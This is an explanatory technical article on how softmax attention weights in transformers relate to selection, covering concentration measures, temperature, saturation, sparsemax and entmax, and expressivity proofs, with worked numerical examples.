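# What softmax attention weights show about selection in trained transformers

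## Attention weights and four meanings of selection

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and represents each one by a vector (a list of numbers). Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and today's large language models build on it. Most of a transformer's computation works on one token's vector at a time. The attention step carries information from one token to another, using units called attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weight for every visible token and returns a weighted average. The softmax function produces the weights by turning a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1.

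People often read the bright cells in a heat map of attention weights as the tokens that the model picked. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, trace this habit back to the first large uses of softmax inside networks, around 2014. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, observe that analysts often treat a large weight as evidence of importance without saying so. Specialists also disagree about what the maps look like. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) cites observations that real transformers often focus on very few positions, whereas the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual pattern as diffuse. Part of this disagreement is probably about terms, since "sparse" and "selective" cover several properties, and a head can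 have one without the others.

### One head on four tokens

In the sentence "The old dog barked", with one token per word, an attention head uses three learned matrices to compute its output for "barked". The first turns the vector of "barked" into a query. The second turns the vector of each visible token into a key, and the third turns each of those same vectors into a value vector. The head computes weights from the query and keys, then uses them to average the value vectors.

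Suppose the query for "barked" is (2, 2, 0, 0). A token's score is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, here √4 = 2. For "dog" this gives (2·2 + 2·2)/2 = 4. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, 59.3.

| Token | Key | Score | *e* to the score | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
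| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.017 | (0, 1) |
| old | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.046 | (2, 0) |
| dog | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.920 | (1, 3) |
| barked | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.017 | (−1, 0) |

In symbols, with query $q$, keys $k_j$ of length $d$ and value vectors $v_j$:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j .$$

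The output is (1.00, 2.78), close to the value vector of "dog". The numbers in this example are invented. In a real model, training sets the matrices, and no one designs a head to find the subject of a verb.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and weights. It passes each head's average through one more matrix and adds up the results. The original description instead joins the outputs end to end and applies one large matrix, which *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) points out is equivalent. A heat map of one head therefore covers only one term in the sum, and another head's term may cancel it.

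Attention weights are even harder to interpret when layers are stacked. Each layer adds the sum of its heads' outputs to the token's previous vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "dog" can already contain information about "old", so a weight of 0.92 on that position applies to everything the vector contains by then. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) traces a small example through a model in which training kept almost all parameters at zero. One head's useful work is to average an open-bracket detector over the whole context, which yields a measure of nesting depth. A later head uses this measure to become active only inside nested lists.

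Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and so its weight to exactly 0. In the example, "old" can have nonzero weights only on "The" and itself, and the weight of "The" on itself is 1 regardless of its content. The zeros and the 1 follow from the architecture, so they are not evidence of selection.

### Four properties under one word

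*Exact zeros* are weights of 0, so nothing passes from those tokens. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) state in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that a softmax weight cannot be exactly 0 unless there is a mask, or exactly 1 unless there is only one position. Computer arithmetic can still round a very small weight down to 0. Strobl and colleagues report an argument that, at fixed precision, a head that spreads its weight evenly over a long enough text would have all its weights rounded to 0, even though it favors no token over any other.

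*Concentration* means that a few tokens hold most of the weight. It is a property of the list of weights alone.

*Functional sparsity* means that the output stays the same, or nearly the same, when the low-weight tokens are dropped. Whether this holds can depend on whether the output measured is the head's or the whole model's.

*Selection* proper requires that a token receives its weight because of its content or position, and that the computation depends on that token. Both conditions are claims about what would happen if the input changed. If "dog" and "old" swapped places, or if "cat" replaced "dog", the weight should follow the property responsible for it. Removing the token should make the result worse.

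Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, make related distinctions for engineers who want to shrink a model's memory of past tokens. They separate how many weights are large, how many tokens are needed to hold a given share of the weight, whether the head's output is preserved, and whether task performance is preserved. They argue that none of these implies the next. The first two fall under concentration as defined here, and the last two are functional sparsity at the level of the head and of the task. Their scheme does not cover why a token got its weight.

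Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set of at most 16, and the result is a clear case of selection. At the set sizes used in training, the weight went to the largest item across randomly drawn sets. The researchers call a function "sharp" if a constant number of its inputs suffices to express the output, however many inputs there are. The maximum is sharp, so the task depends on one particular item, and that item receives the weight. Few heads in a language model have a task this well defined.

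### Measuring concentration

Two measures recur in the literature. Entropy, in the per-query form that *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) uses, is

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j .$$

The entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ tokens share the weight equally. It is 0.36 for the weights of "barked" and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for a flat pattern of 0.25 each. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy, which is 1.4 for "barked" and 4 for the flat pattern.

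The 90 percent count is the smallest number of tokens whose weights add up to at least 0.9, found by adding the weights from the largest down. For "barked" the count is 1, since "dog" alone has 0.92. For the flat pattern, three tokens reach only 0.75, so the count is 4. Hardware and systems researchers like this measure because it can be converted into memory use. *SPARTA* (2026), a chip design for running language models on small devices, plots the median count per head at a context of 32,000 tokens. *S-HPLB* (2026) samples the counts in several layers of a model and finds that they differ from head to head.

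The measures usually move together. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) profiled four heads in a video-generation model and found that the logarithm of the share of tokens needed to reach a fixed amount of weight rises almost linearly with entropy, with R² between 0.94 and 0.97. But the measures can also move in opposite directions. If one token has a weight of 0.85 and 150 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 1.17, lower than for four equally weighted tokens, but the 90 percent count is higher, at 51.

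Yang and Li show that long contexts widen this sort of gap, using scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. As the context grows, the share of tokens needed for 90 percent of the weight approaches 0.61. By their formulas, about a dozen of 100,000 tokens would each get more than 24 times the average weight and appear in a heat map as bright cells on a dark row. Together, those dozen tokens hold less than half a percent of the weight, and it takes about 61,000 tokens to reach 90 percent. A claim that attention is concentrated needs a number, preferably a count of the tokens required to reach a given share of the weight.

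### Concentrated weights without the rest

A head whose weights are truly concentrated may still lack the other three properties. The head on "barked" has a 90 percent count of 1, but none of its weights is zero. This matters in practice because small weights still let information through. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which aims to cut connections between tokens in trained language models, drops softmax because penalising its weights would leave small non-zero values.

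If the value vector of "old" in the table were (40, 0) instead of (2, 0), the weights would stay the same, because they don't depend on the value vectors, but the output would become (2.74, 2.78). Dropping the three low-weight tokens and rescaling the weight of "dog" to 1 would then change the output to (1, 3). The first component would shrink by more than half, even though the dropped tokens held only 8 percent of the weight. Yang and Li show that the change exactly equals the omitted weight times the difference between the average value vector of the kept tokens and that of the omitted ones. Here the difference in the first component is about 21.8, and 0.08 × 21.8 gives the drop of 1.74. It follows that if no value vector is longer than $V$, the change is at most $2V$ times the omitted weight. Concentration therefore implies functional sparsity of the head's output when the value vectors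 are also known to be of moderate size, which the heat map doesn't show.

Selection can be absent even when the low-weight tokens are safe to drop. If all four tokens have the value vector (1, 3), the head returns (1, 3) whether its weight is concentrated on "dog", placed entirely on "The", or spread evenly. Removing the small weights changes nothing, but neither does favoring "dog". A less extreme case occurs in trained models with attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first) that receive large weight but supply little content. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) raises the more general question of whether low entropy reflects what the task requires or is a tendency of the training process.

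### Hard attention

Most proofs about selection replace softmax with a simpler rule because exponentials are awkward to analyse, as Lin and Barcelo (2025) explain in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*. Unique-hard attention gives a weight of 1 to the top-scoring token and 0 to all others, and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost tied token (in some papers, the rightmost). Average-hard attention shares the weight equally among all tokens tied for the top score and gives 0 to the rest.

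For the example scores 0, 1, 4, 0, unique-hard and average-hard attention both give all the weight to "dog". If "old" also scored 4, unique-hard attention would give all the weight to "old", the leftmost of the two, and average-hard attention would give each of them one half. Softmax would give each of them 0.49 and each of the other tokens 0.01. Average-hard attention is closer to softmax because it is the limit of softmax as the temperature (a number that divides the scores before softmax) goes to zero. It can also produce weights of exactly zero without concentrating the rest on a few tokens. If 500 of 1,000 tokens tie for the highest score, half of the weights are exactly 0 and the 90 percent count is 450. Such a head might well be selective, for instance if the 500 tokens were all the nouns in a text and the model needed an average over nouns.

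It is open to dispute whether either rule is a fair model of a trained head. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* defends the unique-hard rule partly by citing transformers trained on bracket-matching languages, whose second layer learned effectively unique-hard attention. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that softmax can only approximate the zeros of average-hard attention, which in turn cannot produce the unequal weights that softmax routinely gives. In 2025, Lin and Barcelo still considered it unclear how well the theory of hard attention approximates that of softmax transformers.

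### What a network can express and what training finds

An expressivity result is a proof that some setting of a network's parameters computes or approximates a given function, or that no setting does. Learnability concerns whether training finds such a setting in practice. Training may miss suitable parameters even when they exist, but it cannot succeed if there are none, which is why Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability.

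The standard example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer for it in 2022, but trained transformers fail to learn it. In one set of experiments that Strobl and colleagues cite, they failed even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) attributes this to sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. In PARITY, flipping any bit changes the answer. Transformers that fit highly sensitive functions must be in very steep minima of the training loss, which are hard for training to reach and stay in.

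FIRST, the function that returns the first bit of a string, is a very simple case of picking one token by position. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with randomly drawn parameters will, with probability 1, fail to compute FIRST once the strings are long enough. Almost every parameter setting yields a function with many long inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, and FIRST has no such inputs because flipping the first bit always changes its output. In the paper's experiments, however, transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. Judging a trained model by the theorem alone would therefore be misleading for a 50-bit string, as would judging it by the experiments alone for an enormously long one.

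Proofs with more realistic assumptions may be a better guide. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, work with softmax and the coarse rounding of real hardware, and let the network's size grow slowly with the length of the context. Their constructions suggest that a model that does poorly on long contexts needs to be bigger, rather than needing more precise arithmetic as earlier constructions suggested. When they trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles, larger models handled longer contexts better, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had a negligible effect. They warn that their results overestimate what models learn. For example, one of their theorems covers every task that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can perform, but transformers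 are hard to train on such tasks.

For the head on "barked", a proof can show that some matrices would put nearly all the weight on the subject of the sentence, and a heat map can show that this head gave "dog" a weight of 0.92. Neither shows whether the trained head would also attend to the subject in a different sentence, or whether the model would perform worse if it didn't.

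## How softmax turns scores into weights

With a temperature $T$ included, the softmax weight of token $i$ for a query with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} .$$

Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, explain the name "softmax" as a blend of "soft" and "argmax", the operation that picks out the largest entry of a list. How closely softmax approximates argmax depends on the scores, the temperature ($T = 1$ in the "barked" example) and the number of tokens.

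### Only score differences matter

Dividing one weight by another cancels the sum in the denominator:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(s_i - s_j)/T} .$$

"Dog" scored 3 points more than "old", so its weight is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as large. If all four scores rose by 100, no weight would change. A score of 4 is therefore high or low only relative to the other scores in the same softmax, so comparing raw scores across heads or queries makes little sense.

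The ratio between two tokens' weights also doesn't depend on any other token's score. If the sentence had fifty more words and the existing scores stayed the same, "dog" and "old" would both lose weight, but "dog" would still have 20 times as much as "old". Each individual weight does depend on the scores of all the tokens being attended to. A token's weight can therefore halve from one text to another because the second text includes another high-scoring token, even if the first token matches the query equally well in both.

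Because exponentials are always positive, no visible token gets a weight of exactly 0, rounding aside. For three tokens, the simplex is a triangle. At its corners one token has all the weight, and along its edges at least one token has zero weight, so softmax weights always lie strictly inside. Softmax can produce any interior point, since scores of $T \ln p_i$ give the weights $p_i$. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, points out that an earlier argument about how fast softmax can change relied on the weights (½, ½, 0, …, 0), which softmax never produces.

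### A compromise between score and entropy

Softmax is also the solution to an optimisation problem, and this second definition explains why it never gives a zero. Among all lists $p$ in the simplex, look for the one with the largest value of

$$\sum_i p_i s_i - T\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The first term is the average score, which is highest when all the weight sits on the top token. The second is the temperature times the entropy, which favors equal weights. To find the best compromise, add a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint that the weights sum to 1 and set the derivative for each $p_i$ to zero:

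$$s_i - T(\ln p_i + 1) - \mu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_i = e^{s_i/T} \cdot e^{-1-\mu/T} .$$

The last factor is the same for every token, and the constraint sets it to one over the sum of the exponentials, which gives softmax. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) gives a shorter version of this derivation, and Gao and Pavel add that the maximiser is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

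For the scores 0, 1, 4, 0 at $T = 1$, putting all the weight on "dog" gives an average score of 4 and zero entropy, for a total of 4.00. Equal weights give 1.25 + 1.39 = 2.64. The softmax weights give 3.73 + 0.36, which comes to 4.08 when the terms are added before rounding, slightly better than putting all the weight on "dog".

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero because of the entropy term. The slope of $-p \ln p$ is $-\ln p - 1$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. Moving a small enough amount of weight to a token that had none therefore always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the average score, however low that token's score is. So the 0.017 on "The" is not evidence that "The" is useful to the head, since softmax would give it some weight at any finite score.

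Gao and Pavel also note that softmax weights can be read as the probabilities of a random selection. If we add independent random noise to each score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) whose width is proportional to $T$, and then pick the token with the highest total, the probability of picking token $i$ is exactly $p_i$. We would pick "dog" in 92 percent of such draws. An attention head returns the average over all the possible outcomes, including the 8 percent in which another token is picked, instead of drawing one.

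### From equal weights to one-hot

Lowering the temperature shifts the compromise towards the average score. For the four tokens of the example:

| Temperature | The | old | dog | barked | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.218 | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.218 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.149 | 0.669 | 0.091 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.920 | 0.017 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

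As the temperature $T$ grows without limit, each weight approaches ¼. As $T$ falls towards zero, the weight on "dog" approaches 1 and the others approach 0. Veličković and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature never increases the entropy of the weights. It also leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, so it gives more weight to the top-scoring token even if that token is the wrong one.

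*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proves that if several tokens tie for the top score, the limit as $T \to 0$ is average-hard attention. If "old" scored 3.9 and "dog" scored 4, "dog" would get 1.1 times the weight of "old" at $T = 1$, 2.7 times at $T = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times at $T = 0.01$. In the limit, a token that leads by one billionth gets all the weight, while two tokens that tie exactly get half each. Softmax at a positive temperature has no such jump, and it gives two tokens nearly equal weights whenever the difference between their scores is small compared with $T$.

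### How large a lead has to be

Suppose that one token leads by a gap $g$ and the other $n-1$ tokens all have the same score. The leader's weight is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-g/T}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = T \ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\,(n-1)\right).$$

For a weight of 99 percent, $p/(1-p)$ is 99 and the required gap is $T \ln(99(n-1))$. At $T = 1$:

| Tokens | Gap for 50% | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% |
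|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 128,000 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 16.4 |

The middle of the simplex offers a check: Nair uses the scores $(\ln(n-1), 0, \dots, 0)$ as a worked case, and they put exactly half the weight on the first token, as the formula requires. The gap grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Still, going from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 costs 4.9 points, slightly more than going from half the weight to 99 percent of it at a fixed length. (What happens to heads whose gaps do not keep up is the subject of a later section.)

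In practice, the other tokens' scores differ, so the formula gives bounds on the leader's weight. If the gap between the leader and the runner-up is at least $T \ln(99(n-1))$, the leader gets at least 99 percent of the weight, even if every other token ties with the runner-up. To reach 99 percent, the spread between the highest and lowest scores must be at least that large, even if every other token has the lowest score. For "barked", the gap is 3 and the spread is 4, so the weight of "dog" must be between 0.87 and 0.95, and its actual value is 0.92.

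The bound on the spread is more useful for interpreting trained models. A head whose scores span less than 11.5 points over 1,000 tokens can't give 99 percent of its weight to one of them, whatever its matrices look like. If ten of the 1,000 tokens tie for the highest score, a smaller gap of 9.2 points between them and the rest is enough for the ten together to hold 99 percent.

### Saturation

How strongly do the weights respond when a score changes? Differentiating the softmax formula gives

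$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,p_i\,(\delta_{ij} - p_j), \qquad\text{or in matrix form}\qquad J = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix $J$ is called the Jacobian. At $T = 1$ a token's weight responds to its own score with slope $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, 0.07 at the 0.92 of "dog", and about 0.01 at 0.99. It is also about 0.01 at a weight of 0.01. A head in this state is saturated.

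The slope of a single weight never exceeds ¼ at $T = 1$, but the list as a whole can change faster because any weight one token gains comes from the others. When two tokens share nearly all the weight equally, raising one score while lowering the other by the same amount changes each weight at a rate of almost ½. Nair proves that ½ is the exact upper limit under all the usual ways of measuring the size of a change. Much of the earlier literature had assumed 1, and one paper had reported ¼. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a bound of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the largest weight. This bound falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.02 at $p = 0.99$.

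This affects training because the error signal that corrects a score passes backwards through the Jacobian. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes as token $i$ gains weight, and $\bar g$ the average of these rates under the current weights. The signal that reaches the score of token $i$ is then $p_i(g_i - \bar g)/T$, a form that Martins and Astudillo give for computing it efficiently. Suppose that $T = 1$, that a head has put 0.99 on the wrong token and 0.01 on the right one, and that moving all the weight to the right token would lower the loss by 1. The signal on the right token's score has size 0.0099, about 25 times weaker than the 0.25 it would have if the head had put 0.5 on each token. The same Jacobian appears in the training equations of *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, discussed in a later section.

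When a head is saturated, small changes in score barely move its weights, but they still change the odds, $p/(1-p)$. At $T = 1$, raising a token's score by one point multiplies its odds by 2.7, whatever its weight. For a token with a weight of 0.99, the odds rise from 99 to 269, but the weight rises only to 0.996. A different token can still take the most weight if its score rises by more than the gap between it and the leading token. If the weights hold steady after a slight change to the input, the reason may be saturation, so larger changes are worth trying before concluding that the head reliably prefers that token.

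### Why transformers divide by the square root of the key dimension

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the division by $\sqrt{d}$ in *Attention Is All You Need*, where keys have $d = 64$ entries. They reasoned that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each product of two entries also has variance 1, and the sum of $d$ such products has variance $d$. With 64 entries, a score has a standard deviation of 8 before the division.

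Before the scores are divided by 8, the difference between two tokens' scores has a standard deviation of about 11. With only two tokens, a difference of 4.6 gives one of them 99 percent of the weight, so about two random pairs in three would look like a decisive choice. Dividing by 8 reduces the standard deviation to 1.4, and fewer than one pair in a hundred reaches 99 percent. Without the division, heat maps of an untrained model would be full of bright cells that reflect only the length of the vectors.

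Vaswani and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from very small gradients. In support, they cite an earlier finding that undivided dot products did about as well as additive attention (which computes scores with a small network) for short keys, but worse for long ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation as the standard account: large dot products can make the weights nearly one-hot early in training, which leaves the gradients poorly scaled. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention* (2023) finds that softmax without the division badly distorts the distribution of the scores even at $d = 16$. It adds that dot products can become large for reasons unrelated to dimension. Training is an obvious candidate, since the query and key entries in a trained head need not stay independent or keep a variance of 1. The division therefore gives the scores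 a sensible scale at the start of training but doesn't guarantee one at the end.

Training can undo the division by $\sqrt{64}$. Doubling every entry of the query matrix doubles every score, which is equivalent to halving the temperature, so multiplying the matrix by eight cancels the division. Dividing the scores therefore doesn't limit what a head can express, though it changes what it is likely to learn. For the same reason, one head may have lower entropy than another simply because its query and key matrices have larger entries.

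Veličković and colleagues turn this into a bound. For undivided scores, the spread is at most

$$2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y\rVert\,\max_i \lVert x_i\rVert ,$$

where $y$ is the vector behind the query, the $x_i$ are the vectors behind the keys, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. Transformers commonly normalise the vectors before this step, which holds their lengths roughly fixed, so a sharper head needs larger matrices. The bound is a ceiling that a head reaches only if its vectors line up with the directions that the matrices stretch most. It also puts a price on proofs that let the temperature go to zero. In a model with a fixed temperature, the same limit requires parameters that grow without end.

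### Sparsemax and entmax

Other maps from scores to the simplex can reach its edges, where at least one weight is exactly 0. Martins and Astudillo introduced sparsemax, which returns the point of the simplex closest to the list of scores in Euclidean distance. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with 0, with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to 1.

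Three tokens have scores 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Sparsemax finds its threshold $\tau$ from the largest $k$ at which 1 plus $k$ times the $k$-th highest score exceeds the sum of the $k$ highest scores. This holds for $k = 2$, since 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 exceeds 2.0, but not for $k = 3$, since 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 is less than 2.1. Two tokens therefore keep some weight, and $\tau$ is their total score minus 1, divided by 2, which is 0.5. The weights are 0.7, 0.3 and exactly 0. Softmax raises *e* to the same scores, which gives 3.32, 2.23 and 1.11, and divides each by their sum, 6.65, so its weights are about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

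| Map | Score 1.2 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

The middle row belongs to a family called entmax, from Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They observe that sparsemax solves the same kind of problem as softmax, with $\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$ in place of the usual entropy. A more general entropy with one parameter $a$ (α in the papers) connects the two. At $T = 1$ it leads to the weights

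$$p_i = \big[(a-1)\,s_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(a-1)} ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers by 0. Softmax is the limit as $a$ approaches 1, and sparsemax is the case $a = 2$. Every $a$ above 1 can give exact zeros, but the value 1.5 is more lenient than 2. In the example, 1.5-entmax would drop the third token only if its score fell to −0.4 or lower, and the weights would then be 0.64, 0.36 and 0.

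*Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) shows when such a map puts all the weight on one token. Suppose the entropy is a sum of terms $h(p_i)$ and the top-scoring token has all the weight. Moving a small weight $\varepsilon$ to the runner-up lowers the average score by $\varepsilon$ times the score gap and raises the entropy by about $\varepsilon(h'(0) - h'(1))$, where $h'$ is the slope of $h$. The one-hot list is therefore best if the gap is at least $h'(0) - h'(1)$. For sparsemax the two slopes are ½ and −½, so a gap of 1 is enough. For entmax in general the required gap is $1/(a-1)$, which is 2 for 1.5-entmax. For softmax $h'(0)$ is infinite, so no finite gap is enough.

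The score gap at which sparsemax gives the top-scoring token all the weight does not depend on the number of tokens. At $T = 1$, that gap is 1 whether there are 16 tokens or 128,000, while softmax needs gaps of 7.3 and 16.4, respectively, to give the top token 99 percent. Below a certain positive temperature, sparsemax matches average-hard attention exactly, even when tokens tie for the top score, while softmax only approaches it.

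Sparsemax's exact zeros affect which scores training can correct. Among tokens with positive weight, sparsemax doesn't saturate. Peters and colleagues note that its Jacobian is the same for the weights (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The slope of the first weight with respect to its own score is 0.5 in both cases, whereas softmax would have a slope of about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. But the score of a token with zero weight gets no gradient until it reaches the threshold, whereas softmax would give it a weak one.

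An exact zero also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the first token were removed from the example, sparsemax would give the remaining two 0.85 and 0.15, so the token that previously had zero weight would now have a noticeable share. Under softmax, the ratio between these two tokens is 2.0 with or without the first. A zero from sparsemax therefore means that the token scored too low in that particular context, not that it is irrelevant to the query. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) and other work have brought entmax into transformers, and a later section looks at models trained to have zeros.

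### Attention as kernel regression

Statisticians used a similar weighted average long before transformers. Nadaraya–Watson regression estimates the unknown value at a new point by averaging the known values at other points, with weights that decrease with distance. A function called the kernel determines how the weights decrease, and its width is called the bandwidth. In an attention head, the query corresponds to the new point, the keys to the locations of the known points, and the value vectors to the values observed there.

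Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, make the match exact for queries and keys of length 1. For such vectors $q \cdot k = 1 - \tfrac12\lVert q-k\rVert^2$. Putting this into softmax and cancelling the constant leaves

$$p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_i\rVert^2}{2T}\right),$$

a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\sqrt{T}$. The Gaussian has tails that never reach zero, which is another way to see why softmax has none. Sparsemax corresponds to the Epanechnikov kernel, an upside-down parabola that is zero beyond a certain radius, and 1.5-entmax corresponds to its square, the biweight kernel. For both, the radius adjusts to the scores of each query.

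Queries and keys in ordinary heads do not have length 1. If they did, with 64 dimensions and the usual division by 8, scores could range only from −0.125 to 0.125, and no token could have more than about 1.28 times the weight of another. Concentrated heads therefore need longer vectors. For vectors of any length, $q \cdot k = \tfrac12(\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - \lVert q-k\rVert^2)$. The $\lVert q\rVert^2$ term cancels in softmax, but the $\lVert k\rVert^2$ term does not, so each weight is proportional to a Gaussian in distance times a factor that grows with the key's length, and a long key can get a large weight without being the nearest to the query.

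Santos and colleagues test the idea in Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant designed so that queries and keys are identical and have unit length, which means the kernel interpretation holds as stated. On a benchmark that asks models to infer the rules of artificial languages from examples, replacing the Gaussian kernel with sparsemax changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points at any training set size. All of their models have fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open how larger ones would behave.

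The kernel view also distinguishes cells that are bright because the bandwidth is narrow from those that are bright because the nearest key has no close neighbors. If "dog" occurred twice in the example sentence with the same key, each occurrence would get a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.92, although both would match the query as well as before. Repetition can make a head look less concentrated without changing what it responds to, so it is safer to add up the weights of tokens with near-identical keys before counting how many tokens a head favors.

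## Proofs that attention can approximate almost any mapping

A family of networks is a universal approximator for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every error tolerance, some network in the family approximates the function within that tolerance. For transformers, these functions usually map one sequence of $n$ vectors to another. Yun and colleagues proved the first universal approximation theorem for transformers in 2019. It covers continuous functions on a bounded domain that are permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. Adding position information to each token removes the equivariance restriction.

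The main difficulty is making each token's output depend on its context. A feed-forward network works on one token's vector at a time, so on its own it must treat "barked" the same way in every sentence. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2023) describes how the proof solves this problem. The attention layers compute a contextual mapping, which gives each token a code that depends on the token and the rest of its sequence. For example, "barked" must get different codes in "The old dog barked" and "The young dog barked". A feed-forward network then works as a lookup table from codes to outputs. The proof first rounds the inputs to a grid to keep this table finite.

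Yun and colleagues treated softmax as a stand-in for hardmax, this literature's name for hard attention. Their construction is very deep, taking about $10^4$ attention layers when each token's vector has four entries, each rounded to one of 10 levels. Kim and colleagues later needed only $2n$ layers. Kajitsuka and Sato attribute these depths to treating softmax as hardmax, and they prove that a single layer of hardmax attention can't be a contextual mapping, however many heads it has.

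A small example shows why. Let each token be a single number, and compare the sequences (−3, −1, 1, 3) and (−3, −2, 2, 3). For the query at 3, a head's score for a token is a constant times that token's number. A head that uses only its top-scoring tokens selects 3 if the constant is positive and −3 if it is negative. If the constant is zero, all four tokens tie and their average is 0. Every such head therefore returns the same output for both sequences, and the token 3 gets the same code in each. Softmax also gives the two middle tokens some weight, so its outputs differ. With scores of half the token's number, the weighted average is 1.99 for the first sequence and 2.24 for the second.

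### Any sparse pattern, given the right inputs

Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, ask about the weights themselves instead of the output. They set a sequence length $n$, a limit $k$ on the number of nonzero weights in any row or column of the pattern, and a limit $\gamma$ on the ratio between nonzero weights in a row. Their theorem provides one pair of query and key matrices that works for every pattern within these limits. For each pattern there is an input sequence on which the head comes close to it, in two respects:

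- a token whose target weight is zero gets less than $\varepsilon_1$ times the weight of any token whose target is nonzero;
- the ratios between the nonzero weights are right up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon_2}$.

A sufficient length for the keys is

$$d \ge \frac{32k^2}{\varepsilon_2^2}\,\max\!\left(\ln\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon_1}+\varepsilon_2,\ 1\right)^{2}\big(2\ln n+\ln(n-1)+\ln 2\big),$$

which grows only as the logarithm of $n$ if everything else stays fixed.

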